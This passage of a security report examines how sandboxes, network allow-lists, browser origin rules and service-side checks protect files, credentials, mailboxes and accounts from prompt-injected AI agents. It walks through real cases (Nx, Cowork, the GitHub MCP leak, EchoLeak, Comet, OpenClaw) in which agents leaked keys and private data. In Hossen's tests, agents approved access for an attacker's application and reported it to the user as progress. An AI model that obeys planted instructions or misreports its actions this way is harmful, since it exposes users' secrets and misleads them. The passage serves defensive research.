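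Other people report no concerns. *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents* (2026) asked participants to describe their concerns or write that they had none, and 36.5 percent reported none. Data privacy came up in 16.5 percent of answers, as often as reduced human connection. But the survey covered AI designed for social interaction, and people might answer differently about an agent that can send their email.

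These studies suggest that some users think about their accounts and private information as well as their computers. The studies are too small and varied to show whether most users would rather lose a week's files or have an agent send an embarrassing message to every client. The table below therefore compares the assets by the harm an attacker could do and how far the user could undo it, not by how much users value them.

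### The assets compared

| Asset | Where it lives | What harm looks like | Can the user undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | The user's computer or a rented server | An attacker installs malware, uses its computing power or makes it unusable | Usually, by reinstalling the system |
| Files | The disk, backups and online storage | An attacker reads client work, inserts faulty code or deletes documents | A backup can restore files but can't make them private again |
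| Credentials | Configuration files, password stores and connector providers' servers | An attacker copies a key and uses it elsewhere | Replacing the key stops further use but doesn't reverse earlier use |
| Sessions | Browser cookies and the service's own records | An attacker continues the user's signed-in session | Ending the session stops further use but doesn't reverse earlier use |
| Mailbox | The mail provider's servers, with copies on devices | An attacker reads messages, sends new ones, deletes warnings or resets passwords | Deleted mail may be recoverable; an email that someone has read can't be taken back |
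| Money | Banks, payment services and accounts that bill the user | An attacker transfers funds, buys things or runs up a cloud bill | Sometimes, especially if the user reports it quickly |
| Records in outside services | GitHub, calendars, customer databases and similar services | An attacker reads, changes or deletes records, or makes private ones public | Often, if the service keeps earlier versions, but not after disclosure |
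| Reputation | Other people's opinions and public pages | An attacker sends or publishes something in the user's name | Only partly, through corrections and apologies |
| Agent's memory | Files on the machine or the agent provider's servers | An attacker learns about the user's life or plants false information that affects later tasks | The user can correct entries they notice but can't reverse disclosure |

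Much of this damage happens outside the machine, so reinstalling the laptop's operating system or restoring a backup of the project folder would not repair it.

Disclosure is the hardest harm to reverse. The freelancer can revoke and replace a leaked key, but can't replace a client's confidential plans. Even keys often still work long after a leak. GitGuardian retested secrets that had been valid in 2022 and found that more than 64 percent still worked in January 2026. Removing a key from published code may not help, because other people may have copied the code. Chen and colleagues found that keys developers had removed from 107 repositories survived in more than 50 independent copies.

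Money is sometimes easier to recover than information. The FBI tries to stop fraudulent transfers by asking banks to freeze the receiving accounts. In 2025 it did this in 3,900 cases and froze $679 million, or 58 percent of the $1.16 billion that criminals had tried to steal. Those cases are a tiny fraction of all complaints. An account takeover can involve 50 or more simultaneous transfers to different accounts. The FBI stresses that victims must act immediately, but a freelancer who lets an agent work overnight might not notice the transfers until morning.

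### Why the mailbox matters so much

A mailbox can give an attacker access to other accounts because many services use email to check who someone is. To get into the freelancer's account with the cloud provider, for example, an attacker can enter the freelancer's email address on the sign-in page and claim to have forgotten the password. The provider then emails a reset link, and anyone who can read that email can use the link to choose a new password.

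Read access to the freelancer's mailbox is enough for the attack if an injected instruction leads the agent to read the reset link and pass it on through another tool. A connector labeled "read-only" can therefore put other accounts at risk, even though it can't send email.

This also weakens the protection around the cloud key. Even if a sandbox keeps the agent away from the key file, an attacker who resets the cloud account's password may be able to sign in and create a new key. A second proof of identity can block this if the service requires it after a reset and doesn't send the code to the same mailbox. Banks and other cautious services often have further checks, so an attacker who controls a mailbox doesn't automatically control every account connected to it.

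Old messages help the attacker decide what to try. Receipts and welcome emails show which services the freelancer uses, and invoices show which clients owe money and how the freelancer normally writes to them. An attacker who can send from the account could use these details to ask a client to pay into a different bank account, as in business email compromise. The request would come from the freelancer's real address and could continue an existing conversation, so the client would have little reason to doubt it. The client might lose the payment and stop working with the freelancer.

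## When does isolating the machine protect files and credentials?

A sandbox is most likely to protect files and credentials when attackers have to run their own code on the user's machine. The code must read a secret and then send it somewhere, and a sandbox can block either step. The theft through malicious Nx packages in August 2025 is a good test because several companies later examined what the attackers took and how they got it off the machines.

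### What the Nx packages took

In *S1ngularity*, Strumpflohner (2025) gives the Nx team's account of how an attacker exploited a flaw in the project's automated GitHub workflows and stole the token the team used to publish its software. For about four hours, the attacker's versions were available on npm, the registry from which JavaScript developers install libraries. Nx has about 6 million installs a week.

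An npm package can run a script as soon as it is installed, so developers could lose their secrets just by installing Nx. *s1ngularity* (Kurmi, 2025) reports that the Nx script collected the machine's environment variables, got the user's access token from GitHub's command-line program, and copied the npm settings file from the home folder. It started any AI coding tools it found, with approval prompts turned off, and told them to search the disk for files likely to hold secrets. It then used the stolen token to create a public repository in the victim's GitHub account and uploaded everything there. It also changed the terminal's startup files so that opening a new window would try to shut down the computer.

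The number of machines affected by the Nx attack is unknown. The often-repeated figure of 1,079 developer machines, which Ganesan also gives, comes from the summary of GitGuardian's *The Nx "s1ngularity" attack* (2025), but the article itself counts 1,079 public repositories that each contained at least one stolen secret, with 2,349 different secrets among them. One machine could produce several repositories if the package ran more than once. SecurityWeek quotes the security company Wiz as saying that the malware also ran on automated build servers. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* puts the number of users with leaked secrets at over 1,700.

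The AI tools contributed little to the theft. Most of the stolen secrets came from ordinary code that searched known locations. GitGuardian found that the script tried to use the AI tools on 366 systems but got the list of files it requested on only 95. Wiz says attempts failed because Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests, some tools weren't set up properly, and others searched only Nx's own folder. It also reports that almost a quarter of the Gemini searches failed because Gemini's default settings restricted it to the project folder, even though the script had turned off its approval prompts. The roughly 20,000 files stolen using the AI tools contained fewer than 100 different working secrets.

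On August 28, the thieves used the stolen GitHub tokens to make private repositories public, without needing access to the victims' machines again. Wiz counted over 6,700 of these repositories from at least 480 accounts, while GitGuardian counted 10,767. Almost 90 percent of the stolen GitHub tokens still worked that morning, more than 24 hours after GitHub had removed the first uploads. GitHub later revoked most of the tokens. A sandbox on a victim's laptop could have prevented this second stage only by keeping the token from leaving the laptop.

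### The same theft under three settings

If the freelancer's agent had run a command to install Nx during those four hours, what the thieves got would have depended on the sandbox around that command. The outcomes below follow from the published descriptions of the script, not from a test.

With no sandbox, the script has the freelancer's full access. It can read every secret it looks for, upload them and change the startup files. The only limits are accidental. The script skipped Windows machines, and Wiz notes that it uploaded data only when the victim had GitHub's command-line program installed.

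The second setting allows reading but blocks network access. If it blocks all access, the agent can't download Nx, so the theft never starts. But the freelancer needs to install libraries, so a realistic version allows access only to the npm registry. The script then runs and reads the same secrets, but it can't upload them to GitHub. The AI tools also fail, because they start inside the same sandbox and can't reach the companies that run their models. The script can't change the startup files because they are outside the folders the sandbox lets commands change.

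This protection disappears if the allowed list includes GitHub's programming interface, the address the script used for its upload. A web developer has good reasons to allow it, and some products allow GitHub by default. Anthropic warned in its October 2025 documentation that allowing broad domains such as github.com could let data out. Even a sandbox that requires approval for each new address might not help. Kurmi notes that normal package installations don't contact GitHub's programming interface, but the freelancer would have to know that to find the request suspicious.

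The third setting hides the home folder and leaves the network open. The script can no longer read the npm settings file or the private keys stored there. It also can't read the GitHub token if GitHub's program keeps it in a file in the home folder, but a rule about folders may not cover a token kept in the operating system's password store. Without the token, this script couldn't have created the repository it needed for the upload.

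The third setting hides folders but leaves environment variables in place, so the script can still read the cloud key if the freelancer's terminal loads it into a variable. Anthropic says Claude Code can remove variables that the user specifies before a sandboxed command starts. The script could also read a secret stored in the project folder.

| | No sandbox | Reads allowed, only npm reachable | Home folder hidden, network open |
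|---|---|---|---|
| Keys and tokens in the home folder | Script reads them | Script reads them | Script can't read them |
| Secrets in environment variables | Script reads them | Script reads them | Script reads them unless a setting removes them |
| Upload to GitHub | Succeeds | Fails | Fails if the script can't get a GitHub token |
| Changes to startup files | Succeed | Fail | Fail |
| Later exposure of private repositories | Possible | The thieves have no token to use | Possible only if the script gets a GitHub token |

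Either restriction could have stopped the main theft, but each has a weakness that the other covers. The network rule fails if the script finds an allowed address that accepts uploads. The file rule fails for any secret the freelancer forgot to hide, and a thief with their own account wouldn't need the victim's GitHub token. Anthropic also recommends using both, because a program with free access to files could change the system to give itself network access.

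All of this assumes that the agent installed the package from inside its sandbox. Some victims never asked for the package. Kurmi reports that an Nx extension for the code editor VS Code downloaded the latest version of the package to check its version number, which was enough to run the script. The agent's sandbox doesn't cover an editor extension or a command the freelancer types into an ordinary terminal. A container or virtual machine for the whole project would cover both, as long as the freelancer worked inside it and kept secrets out of it.

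The boundary also has to be in place before the hostile material arrives. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws that let a project run code in Claude Code before the user agreed to trust the folder. In the simplest case, a developer downloaded someone else's project to review it. The project's settings file defined a command to run at startup, and Claude Code ran it before asking whether the developer trusted the folder. Anthropic fixed all three flaws by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before processing the project's settings.

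### When the instruction comes from the user

In Anthropic's phishing exercise of February 2026, Claude sent out a cloud key in 24 of 25 runs, with no malicious software involved. An employee had pasted in a prompt from an email that looked like a colleague's request for help, and one step in the prompt told Claude to read the file where Amazon's cloud tools keep their keys. All 25 runs used the same prompt, so the result doesn't show how often such prompts work in general.

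Defenses in and around the model mostly compare what the agent is about to do with what the user wants. If a web page tells the agent to send a key to a stranger, a monitoring program has a mismatch to detect. Here there was no mismatch, because the instruction was part of the user's own request. Anthropic adds that a human contractor would have followed the same script. A better detector of planted text wouldn't have helped much, since the model was right that the instruction came from the user, who didn't understand what it would do.

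According to Anthropic, a network rule could have blocked the upload regardless of the reason for it, and a file rule could have kept Claude from accessing the key. Claude Code's default settings include neither rule.

The network rule has to refuse unknown addresses outright. By default, Claude Code asks the user about a new address, and an employee who believes a colleague needs this setup done may well approve it. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model reviews the address instead, but it could face the same problem as the first model, since the user did ask for the upload. A list of allowed addresses that only an administrator can extend avoids both problems.

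The file rule has to cover every tool that can open the file, including the built-in file tool that runs outside Claude Code's sandbox. Otherwise Claude could open the key file with that tool and include the key in a command. When the work doesn't require the key, hiding it is better than restricting the network, because hiding it works wherever the attacker tries to send the key. When the work requires cloud access, the employee needs either a strict network rule or a credential broker, which uses the key on the agent's behalf.

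After the exercise, staff discussed the working prompt on Slack, the company's chat service, and shared its text there. Someone pointed out that some of Anthropic's internal agents read Slack. The prompt was now untrusted text in a place where agents would find it. Staff added a marker to the conversation so they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

### An allowed address with an attacker's account behind it

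A strict list of allowed addresses can still let files out. PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* demonstrated this in January 2026, two days after Anthropic released a preview of Cowork. The test user gave Cowork a folder of confidential real estate documents and uploaded a file that was supposed to explain how to analyze them. The file contained hidden instructions, and Cowork followed them without ever asking for approval, sending the attacker a loan estimate that included financial figures and parts of Social Security numbers.

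Cowork's virtual machine blocked almost every outside address, but it had to allow Anthropic's because the product depends on Anthropic's services. One of those services lets users upload files to an Anthropic account. Every customer uses the same address, and the key sent with the request determines which account receives the file. The hidden instructions supplied the attacker's key. The proxy allowed the request because the address was approved, so the file went into the attacker's account, where the attacker could ask Claude about it.

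PromptArmor ran this demonstration on Claude Haiku, a smaller model. In a separate test, Claude Opus 4.5, which resists injection better, sent out customer records by the same route. These demonstrations show that the route was open to any attacker whose injected instructions the model followed, but they don't show how often the attack would succeed.

The security researcher Johann Rehberger had already found this route in Claude's chat service in October 2025 and described it in Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*. His test copied the user's latest conversation into a file and uploaded it to another account. This worked under a network setting called "Package managers only", which a user could easily take to mean that Claude could only download software. Anthropic closed Rehberger's report within an hour as out of scope, treating it as a question of model safety. Five days later it said that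 this had been a mistake and that such reports were in scope.

Anthropic eventually fixed Cowork by adding a second proxy, inside the virtual machine, that intercepts requests to Anthropic's services. Each virtual machine gets its own session token, and the proxy passes only requests that carry it, so a request with the attacker's key fails. The proxy also blocks requests that would make Anthropic's servers fetch material from elsewhere. Rehberger had suggested a similar restriction that would let the sandbox communicate only with the signed-in user's account.

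The check had to be inside the virtual machine because the attacker's key was valid and, to Anthropic's servers, a request from Cowork looks like a request from any other customer's program. The use of that key from someone else's computer could be detected only inside the virtual machine. The location is probably a weakness, since code that took over the virtual machine's kernel might be able to bypass a proxy running inside it. The attacks that PromptArmor and Rehberger demonstrated didn't require control of the kernel.

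Anthropic concluded that each entry on its list let Claude do anything that anyone can do at that address, though the company had treated entries only as places Claude could contact. Allowing Anthropic's address therefore meant allowing uploads to any Anthropic account. The same is true of the freelancer's list. An entry for GitHub permits downloading a library and also publishing a file in a stranger's repository. An entry for a chat service permits posting to any channel the attacker can supply a key for. Anthropic's fix works for one address whose functions the company knows well, and a user would need a similar rule for every other service that accepts uploads.

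### One token for public and private code

An agent can also leak private files without touching the machine. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrated this with the GitHub connector and Claude 4 Opus. The test user had one public repository and several private ones. Anyone can post an issue, such as a bug report, on a public GitHub repository. The researchers posted one with hidden instructions and then, as the user, asked Claude to look at the open issues.

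Claude read the issue, opened the private repositories and published what it found in a pull request (a proposed code change) on the public repository, where anyone could read it. The pull request included the names of private projects and the user's salary and plan to move to South America.

In this attack, Claude asked the connector to read an issue, read a repository and propose a change, and GitHub accepted each request because the user's token permitted it. No step involved a file on the user's computer or an unusual network address, so the strictest sandbox in the previous table would have made no difference unless it blocked GitHub altogether. The researchers also found no fault in the connector's code. Ganesan identifies the cause as a single token that covered every repository the user could reach. That token let text from a public repository influence what Claude did with private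 ones.

Claude Desktop, the application used in the test, asks the user to confirm each tool call by default. Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop checking. A user who did check would have seen a request to read a private repository, even though Claude's task was to review public issues.

Invariant Labs recommends giving the agent access only to the repositories it needs, and proposes a rule that limits each session to one repository. Under that rule, an agent that has read a public issue can't then open private code. The freelancer could follow both recommendations by creating a separate token for each client. A malicious issue on one client's public project then couldn't expose another client's code. But some tasks need two repositories, such as updating a website to work with a change in a shared library.

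GitHub (2025) later announced a narrower protection, in which its connector would scan tool calls involving public repositories for secrets such as access tokens and stop them from leaking. This would help if an injected agent tried to publish a key in a recognizable format. It wouldn't have caught the salary or the travel plans, which are ordinary sentences. It would probably also miss a client's unpublished source code, unless the code contained a key.

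### Secrets and memory inside the sandbox

OpenClaw keeps its keys, memory and standing instructions in its own folder, so running it in a sandbox puts them inside the sandbox with any hostile code the agent downloads. Pearl (2026) tested the consequences in *Thinking Outside The Box* using NemoClaw, NVIDIA's system for running OpenClaw in a sandbox. NemoClaw's network rules are more precise than most because they specify both which addresses are open and which programs may contact each one.

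In Pearl's first test, the user asked OpenClaw to build a tool for tracking cryptocurrency prices, and the agent installed a malicious project it found on GitHub. The project's installation script sent OpenClaw's configuration file, including its keys, to the attacker in a pull request. The script used the attacker's GitHub account rather than the victim's, and GitHub's own programs, which NemoClaw's default rules allow to contact GitHub. OpenClaw recognized the script as malicious only after the script had sent the keys.

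In the second test, another malicious package altered the agent itself by adding an instruction to SOUL.md, the file of standing instructions that OpenClaw reads at the start of each session. The package also set up a scheduled task that kept sending data out through Discord, a chat service, so deleting the package wouldn't have ended the attack. Pearl reports that the agent's memories, skills and logs could be changed in the same way. An attacker could use such changes to make the agent prefer certain malicious packages in later projects or give the user false assurances about security.

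NVIDIA replied that these scenarios fell outside its vulnerability reporting program because NemoClaw exists to limit the damage from such attacks. Pearl disagrees, but both have a point because they are considering different assets. Nothing in the tests escaped to the host computer. In an interview for TechTalks' *Why sandboxing OpenClaw doesn’t stop data exfiltration*, Pearl says that without a sandbox the attacker could also have reached the host's private keys, cloud credentials and browser cookies. But the user still lost the keys stored inside the sandbox and could no longer trust the agent's instructions.

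The tests have some limits. NemoClaw was an early test version, and Pearl had to make four changes to settings or components by hand before starting, such as letting a program contact Discord and installing GitHub's command-line program. Pearl says that NVIDIA has since resolved three of the four issues and that a typical user would have made similar changes. Pearl also works for Lasso, which sells security products for AI.

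A sandbox could prevent the change to SOUL.md by making the file read-only from inside. The user would then have to edit it with a separate program. Pearl told TechTalks that this would be safer but slower, because many people want to tell their agent to update its own instructions. Other agents have this problem too. Anthropic lists memory, project instructions and the saved state of scheduled agents as places where an injection could survive and load again each time the agent starts. A temporary container protects against this by discarding everything at the end of a session, but this also erases the agent's memory.

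Even a protected instruction file doesn't help if the attacker can change the model. *Drive-By Agent Hijacking* (Itach and Luz, 2026) describes a flaw in NemoClaw that affected users who ran the model on their own computer. A single visit to a malicious web page could let an attacker take control of the program that served the model and plant lasting instructions in the model itself.

Amazon's service for running agents' code had a related weakness that put cloud credentials at risk. Smith (2026) reports in *A Package Name Was All It Took to Reach an AI Agent's AWS Credentials* that the researcher Sergio Garcia found that a specially written package name could run commands inside the service's sandbox. The commands stayed in the sandbox, as its designers intended. But if a customer had given the sandbox a role in their Amazon cloud account, as some had, the commands could obtain that role's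 temporary credentials. Amazon fixed the flaw, Garcia found a way around the fix, and Amazon released a second fix in July 2026. Temporary credentials reduce the harm because they expire, but until then a thief can do whatever the role permits.

### Which assets isolation protects

These cases suggest that isolation keeps an asset secret if the asset is absent from the sandbox or has no permitted route out of it. Keeping the asset out of the sandbox is more dependable because nobody has to predict what an attacker might do with an allowed address, such as GitHub, Discord or Anthropic's upload service. For this reason, Claude Code on the web keeps the user's GitHub token outside its sandbox and adds it to approved requests there, as Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes.

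The second condition is necessary for files the agent has to read, such as a client's source code. To check it, the freelancer has to look at what each allowed address and connector can do and whose accounts it can reach. Even if the sandbox's only open address is a registry, the agent can send files out through it if the registry accepts uploads.

Closing every route out of the sandbox wouldn't stop an attacker from rewriting the agent's memory or a project file inside it. To protect these assets, the user has to keep them out of the sandbox, make them read-only, or store a clean copy elsewhere.

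The freelancer can meet the first condition for the cloud key by keeping it out of the sandbox and the agent's environment variables. They can meet the second for client code by having the agent work offline, then reviewing and publishing the changes themselves. A signed-in browser session meets neither condition, because the agent has to use the session and can send data out through the website.

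## What protects email and signed-in accounts?

An agent can read every message in the freelancer's mailbox without opening a file on the laptop. The mail provider keeps the messages on its servers and returns them for any request with a valid session or token. The agent has one because the freelancer signed in or approved the connector. A sandbox that allows connections to the mail provider usually can't control which messages the agent opens, sends or deletes.

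Running the whole browser in a virtual machine would keep a hostile web page away from the laptop's files. But if the freelancer signs in to webmail there, an agent that follows planted instructions can still use the mailbox, just as it could from the laptop's own browser.

Research on isolating agents has mostly focused on assets other than email and signed-in accounts. According to Rashidi, the 39 papers in the survey protect ordinary operating-system resources: files, processes, the network, and any credentials the agent can reach. For accounts, browsers are a better starting point because they have had to protect websites from one another for decades.

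### How browsers keep websites apart

Suppose the freelancer has webmail open in one tab and a stranger's website in another. The stranger's site can run a script, a small program, in the same browser that holds the mailbox's session cookie, but the same-origin policy stops that script from reading the mail.

An origin is the combination of a page's scheme (such as https), hostname and port, so the http and https versions of a page have different origins. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the browser labels each script with the origin of the page that runs it and each piece of data with the origin it came from. The script can read the data only if all three parts match.

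The policy restricts scripts but not people, so the browser allows the freelancer to copy a sentence from an email into a form on another website. The browser treats an agent's clicks and typing much like a person's, even though the agent is software. The agent can therefore read an email, keep the text in its history, open another website and type the text there. The browser doesn't block this because no script has read across origins.

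Wang and colleagues measured how often an attacker could exploit this in agentic browsers (browsers with a built-in agent). They imitated ten kinds of private page, such as email and banking, and five kinds of page where an attacker could plant text, such as Reddit and GitHub. In each run, the agent first did a harmless task with private information, then another on a page with planted instructions. A run counted as a leak only if the agent wrote exactly the information the attacker wanted.

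When the private page was an email account, OpenAI's Atlas browser leaked private information from it in 12 of 15 runs, and Perplexity's Comet did so in 31 of 45 runs across three models. When the researchers removed the planted text, the agents stopped leaking. These are small samples. The private information was also already in the agent's history, so the attacker didn't have to get the agent to open the mailbox.

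In one test scenario, BrowserOS, an open-source agentic browser, leaked private information without any attacker involved. The scenario used a web page that displayed another website inside a frame. When the user asked the agent to summarize the page and write the summary into a text box on it, the agent included private information from the framed website in every run.

A University of Washington study tested seven agentic browsers in early 2026. In four of them, text planted on one page could get the agent to read data from another website, according to Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026).

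Wang and colleagues propose SOPGuard, a version of the same-origin policy for agents. It labels everything the agent reads with its origin and carries the labels to whatever the agent writes. If the agent is about to type text from one origin into a page from another, SOPGuard prompts the user first. In their tests, SOPGuard cut the leaks to zero and slowed the browser by about 2 to 6 percent.

But much ordinary work crosses origins. SOPGuard would ask for approval whenever the freelancer's agent copied a bug description from webmail to GitHub, and a user who gets the same harmless question every day may stop reading it. *SPIDES* (2026), a paper on controlling what browser agents do with information, notes that information can also leak within a single website. In its example, a direct message on a social network tells the agent to copy the user's private recovery email address into their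 public profile. A same-origin rule allows this because the address and the profile are on the same origin.

### Four zones and four ways to cross them

In January 2026, the security company Trail of Bits published a more detailed model of these leaks in *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*. It divides an agentic browser's surroundings into four trust zones: the chat, including the agent's history and working state; the outside servers that run the AI model; the websites the user visits, each a separate zone; and the rest of the internet, where attackers are. Each of the agent's tools can move data between zones, and Trail of Bits identifies four kinds of movement that can cause harm.

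| Violation | What moves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Injection | Untrusted text enters the chat | The agent reads a web page with planted instructions |
| Context in | Private data from a website enters the chat | The agent opens the user's mailbox |
| Reverse context in | Data from the chat changes the user's state on a website | The agent signs the user in to an attacker's account |
| Context out | Data from the chat goes out to the internet | The agent opens a web address that contains the data |

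Injection alone can make an agent give false answers. In one test, a planted document led an agent to report that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the moon. If the attacker can also make the agent send data out of the chat (context out), they can steal the conversation. If the agent can also bring data from signed-in sites into the chat (context in), the user's accounts are exposed too. The account attack worked in several browsers because they automatically attached the user's cookies to the agent's requests. Trail of Bits doesn't name the products because their makers declined to coordinate on disclosure.

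For the third violation in the table, the researchers built a page that led the agent to sign the user in to an account the attacker controlled. A user who didn't notice might then type private information into that account, so the attacker could get it without the agent stealing anything.

It is hard to completely prevent data in an agent's context from leaking. Trail of Bits got data out through web searches and through lookups of addresses on approved websites, so a browser that only restricts which pages the agent opens can still leak data.

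Trail of Bits therefore recommends a rule based on what the agent has already read. An agent that hasn't read anything can contact any website. After reading from one origin, it can contact only that origin. After reading from two or more, it can't send requests at all, because nobody can tell which one influenced its output. This rule would stop a stranger's page from sending the agent to the freelancer's mailbox. It would also block the job the freelancer wants done, which is to read a client's email in webmail and then open GitHub. The rule wouldn't stop a leak within one website. The researchers sent an Instagram user a direct message that led the agent to collect the names of the user's contacts, and those names could reach the attacker through Instagram's own chat.

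### EchoLeak

The best-known attack on an assistant with mailbox access targeted Microsoft 365 Copilot, which is not an agentic browser. Copilot answers employees' questions by retrieving relevant material from their mail, stored files, internal websites and Teams chats. In early 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that a single email could make it leak an organization's private data. Their account is *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025).

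The attacker sent the employee an ordinary email containing instructions. The employee didn't have to open it or click anything. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the email as relevant. To make this more likely, the researchers wrote a long email that covered many common workplace topics. Copilot then followed the instructions, picked out the most sensitive information from the conversation or the material it had retrieved, and put it into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's browser automatically tried to load the image, which sent the information out.

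Microsoft had several defenses against this, and the researchers got past each one:

- A classifier looked for prompt injections in incoming text. The email was worded as advice to its human recipient and never mentioned AI, so the classifier let it through.
- Copilot removed links to outside websites from its answers, but it missed one way of writing them.
- The Copilot page could load images only from a list of approved addresses, most of them Microsoft's own. One of these belonged to a Teams service that would fetch material from any other address on request, so it passed the information on to the attacker.

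The last failure resembles the one in Claude Cowork, where an approved address accepted uploads to any customer's account.

Aim reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finished the patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw and customers didn't need to do anything. Ravia knew of no administrator setting or user behavior that would have prevented the attack, because both the data and the assistant were on Microsoft's servers.

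Ravia thinks the general problem is that an email from outside the organization could direct the model to data from inside it. A rule against this would have stopped the attack even if the email wasn't recognized as malicious. Aim sells a product that enforces such rules, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the reasoning also fits the GitHub case, in which a public issue led an agent to private code.

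A similar attack called ShadowLeak worked on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when a user had connected it to Gmail. Hidden instructions in an email told the agent to find sensitive messages and visit a web address containing them. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the request to that address came from the research agent's servers, so the user's browser and an employer's monitoring software on the laptop may have no record of it. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI had fixed it by early August. There is no public evidence that criminals used it.

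### A Reddit comment that reached Gmail

In July 2025, the browser maker Brave found a way into users' mailboxes through Comet, a competing browser. *Agentic Browser Security*, by Chaikin and Sahib, describes a demonstration in which a user opened a Reddit post and clicked the summary button. One comment contained hidden instructions.

Comet opened the user's Perplexity account page and copied their email address. It then asked Perplexity to send a one-time sign-in code to that address, opened Gmail, where the user was already signed in, and read the code. It posted the address and the code as a reply to the Reddit comment. Anyone who read the reply in time could have taken over the user's Perplexity account, and Comet didn't have to send any email to make this possible.

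Perplexity added a fix two days after Brave's report, but Brave found it incomplete the next day. On August 13 the fix seemed to work, and Brave published its findings a week later. Further testing then showed that Perplexity still hadn't fully solved the problem, so Brave reported it again.

Trail of Bits had already warned Perplexity about this kind of attack. Perplexity hired the firm to test Comet before launch, and in April 2025 the testers built several web pages that could steal a user's Gmail messages when the user asked Comet to summarize the page. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) quotes Perplexity's head of security as saying that the company closed these gaps before launch. Brave's attack differed in its details, but it also used a page the user wanted summarized to reach a signed-in mailbox.

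It is hard to predict which planted text will work. In the audit, Comet followed a fake system warning that contained several accidental spelling mistakes, but identified it as fraudulent after the testers corrected the spelling. Testing only the corrected version would have missed the attack that worked.

Browser extensions, which are small programs added to a browser, can take over its agent without planted text. Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, itself an extension, starts certain built-in tasks when the user clicks, but it didn't check whether the click came from a person. Researchers at Manifold Security found that any other extension could fake the click and make Claude read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar (Constantin, 2026, *AI agent security*). If the user had let Claude act without asking, this happened silently. In September 2026, The Hacker News reported that one malicious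 extension could hijack AI features in five browser products (*One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon*). Making the model better at resisting injection wouldn't fix these flaws, because the faked command appears to come from the user.

### Approving access the user never asked for

The attacks on Copilot and Comet stole information during a single task. In the June 2026 experiment, Hossen tested whether planted text could give an attacker lasting access to an account. All 73 attacks run without defenses succeeded.

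In one scenario, the user asked the agent to read a page about a billing export and summarize the next steps. The page included a two-sentence note that the work couldn't continue until someone cleared an access review. In all 53 attack runs, the agent followed a link to a consent page on another website, pressed "Approve access" for an application the user had never mentioned, and reported this as progress. The consent page always showed an identifier containing the word "privileged", and in ten runs it also included an instruction to review the request before approving.

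The other scenario involved a webhook, which is a web address that a service notifies when something happens in an account. The user asked the agent to complete any pending setup tasks in a guide, and the guide listed an attacker's address as the place to send billing events. The agent registered that address in all 20 runs, although the user hadn't chosen where the account's billing information should go.

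The agents did neither in the 92 runs with a harmless note, so the planted note must have caused this behavior, rather than a general tendency to approve things.

Telling the model that only the user's task could authorize access helped less than it first appeared to. With that instruction, 7 of 10 attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 still succeeded, though with so few runs the true rate could be anywhere from about 35 to 93 percent. The same instruction cut the rate to 1 in 10 on another version of the pages, which labeled the planted note as untrusted and used the standard wording for consent screens. Those cues may have helped the model recognize the situation. An attacker's page is unlikely to include such labels, so a test that includes them can make a defense look much stronger than it is.

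### Checking the approval against the task

Hossen's solution is to have the service check each approval, since that is where the user's authority meets the attacker's choice of what to approve. This addresses the confused deputy problem without relying on the model to notice it. The check uses what Hossen calls an authority envelope, a list of exactly what the user's task authorizes. It works in four steps:

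1. Before the agent opens any page, software creates the envelope from the user's task. For a consent screen, each entry names an application and the account it may enter. For a webhook, it gives the exact web address. A request for a summary authorizes no access, so its envelope is empty.
2. The service receives the envelope through a channel that web pages can't alter.
3. When the agent presses the approval button, the service looks up which application and account the pending request is for. It uses its own records, not the agent's description. For a webhook, it uses the address the agent submitted.
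4. The service completes the request only if it matches an entry in the envelope. Otherwise it returns an error.

With the check in place, the agents were as easy to mislead as before and sent the attacker's request in all 70 runs. Some agents tried again, and the service rejected all 103 requests. In another 73 runs, the user's task did name the application and account or the webhook address. The service accepted all 73 of those requests, so the check was not simply refusing everything.

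Hossen also tried a task that named one account while the page asked for access to another with a similar name. Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted the wrong account in all 5 runs, and the service rejected it each time. GPT-5.5 noticed the mismatch in all 8 of its runs and didn't submit anything. An envelope that named only the application would have let Haiku's mistake through, so the entries have to be specific enough to identify the account.

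The attacker still influenced the agent after the service rejected the request. In 49 of the 53 consent attacks that the service blocked, the agent told the user in its final report to approve the access review. In two others, it wrongly claimed that the access had been approved. A user who trusts the report might press the button, which would give the service a real approval from the account holder. Hossen recommends that the service send its decision directly to the user, separate from the agent's summary.

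The experiment used a test site that never asked for confirmation, and its main tests covered only two models and one note per scenario. In side tests on the labeled pages, an older OpenAI model approved the application in 4 of 10 runs, and in none of 10 when the note was less direct and in small print. The perfect scores therefore apply to a clear note in a prominent place.

The software that created the envelopes also recognized only two forms of task and gave everything else an empty envelope. Real users phrase requests in many ways, and a program that interprets them will sometimes block something the user wanted or allow something they didn't. A vague request such as "finish the setup" would always fail, even if the guide was honest, until the user restated it with the exact address. The test version also didn't compare the scope of the access with the task, so an application the user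 had named could have asked for permission to delete mail when it only needed to read it.

Adoption may be the largest obstacle. The mail provider would have to know that an agent was operating the session, accept envelopes from the user's software and add the check to every page that can grant access. A company that runs agents on its own internal services controls both sides and could start now, but the freelancer can't make GitHub or a mail provider adopt the check. For webhooks, the same check could run in the user's browser or a proxy, because the request contains the full address. A consent approval may contain only a reference to a request stored by the service, so the service has to take part in the check.

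### Rules on web requests

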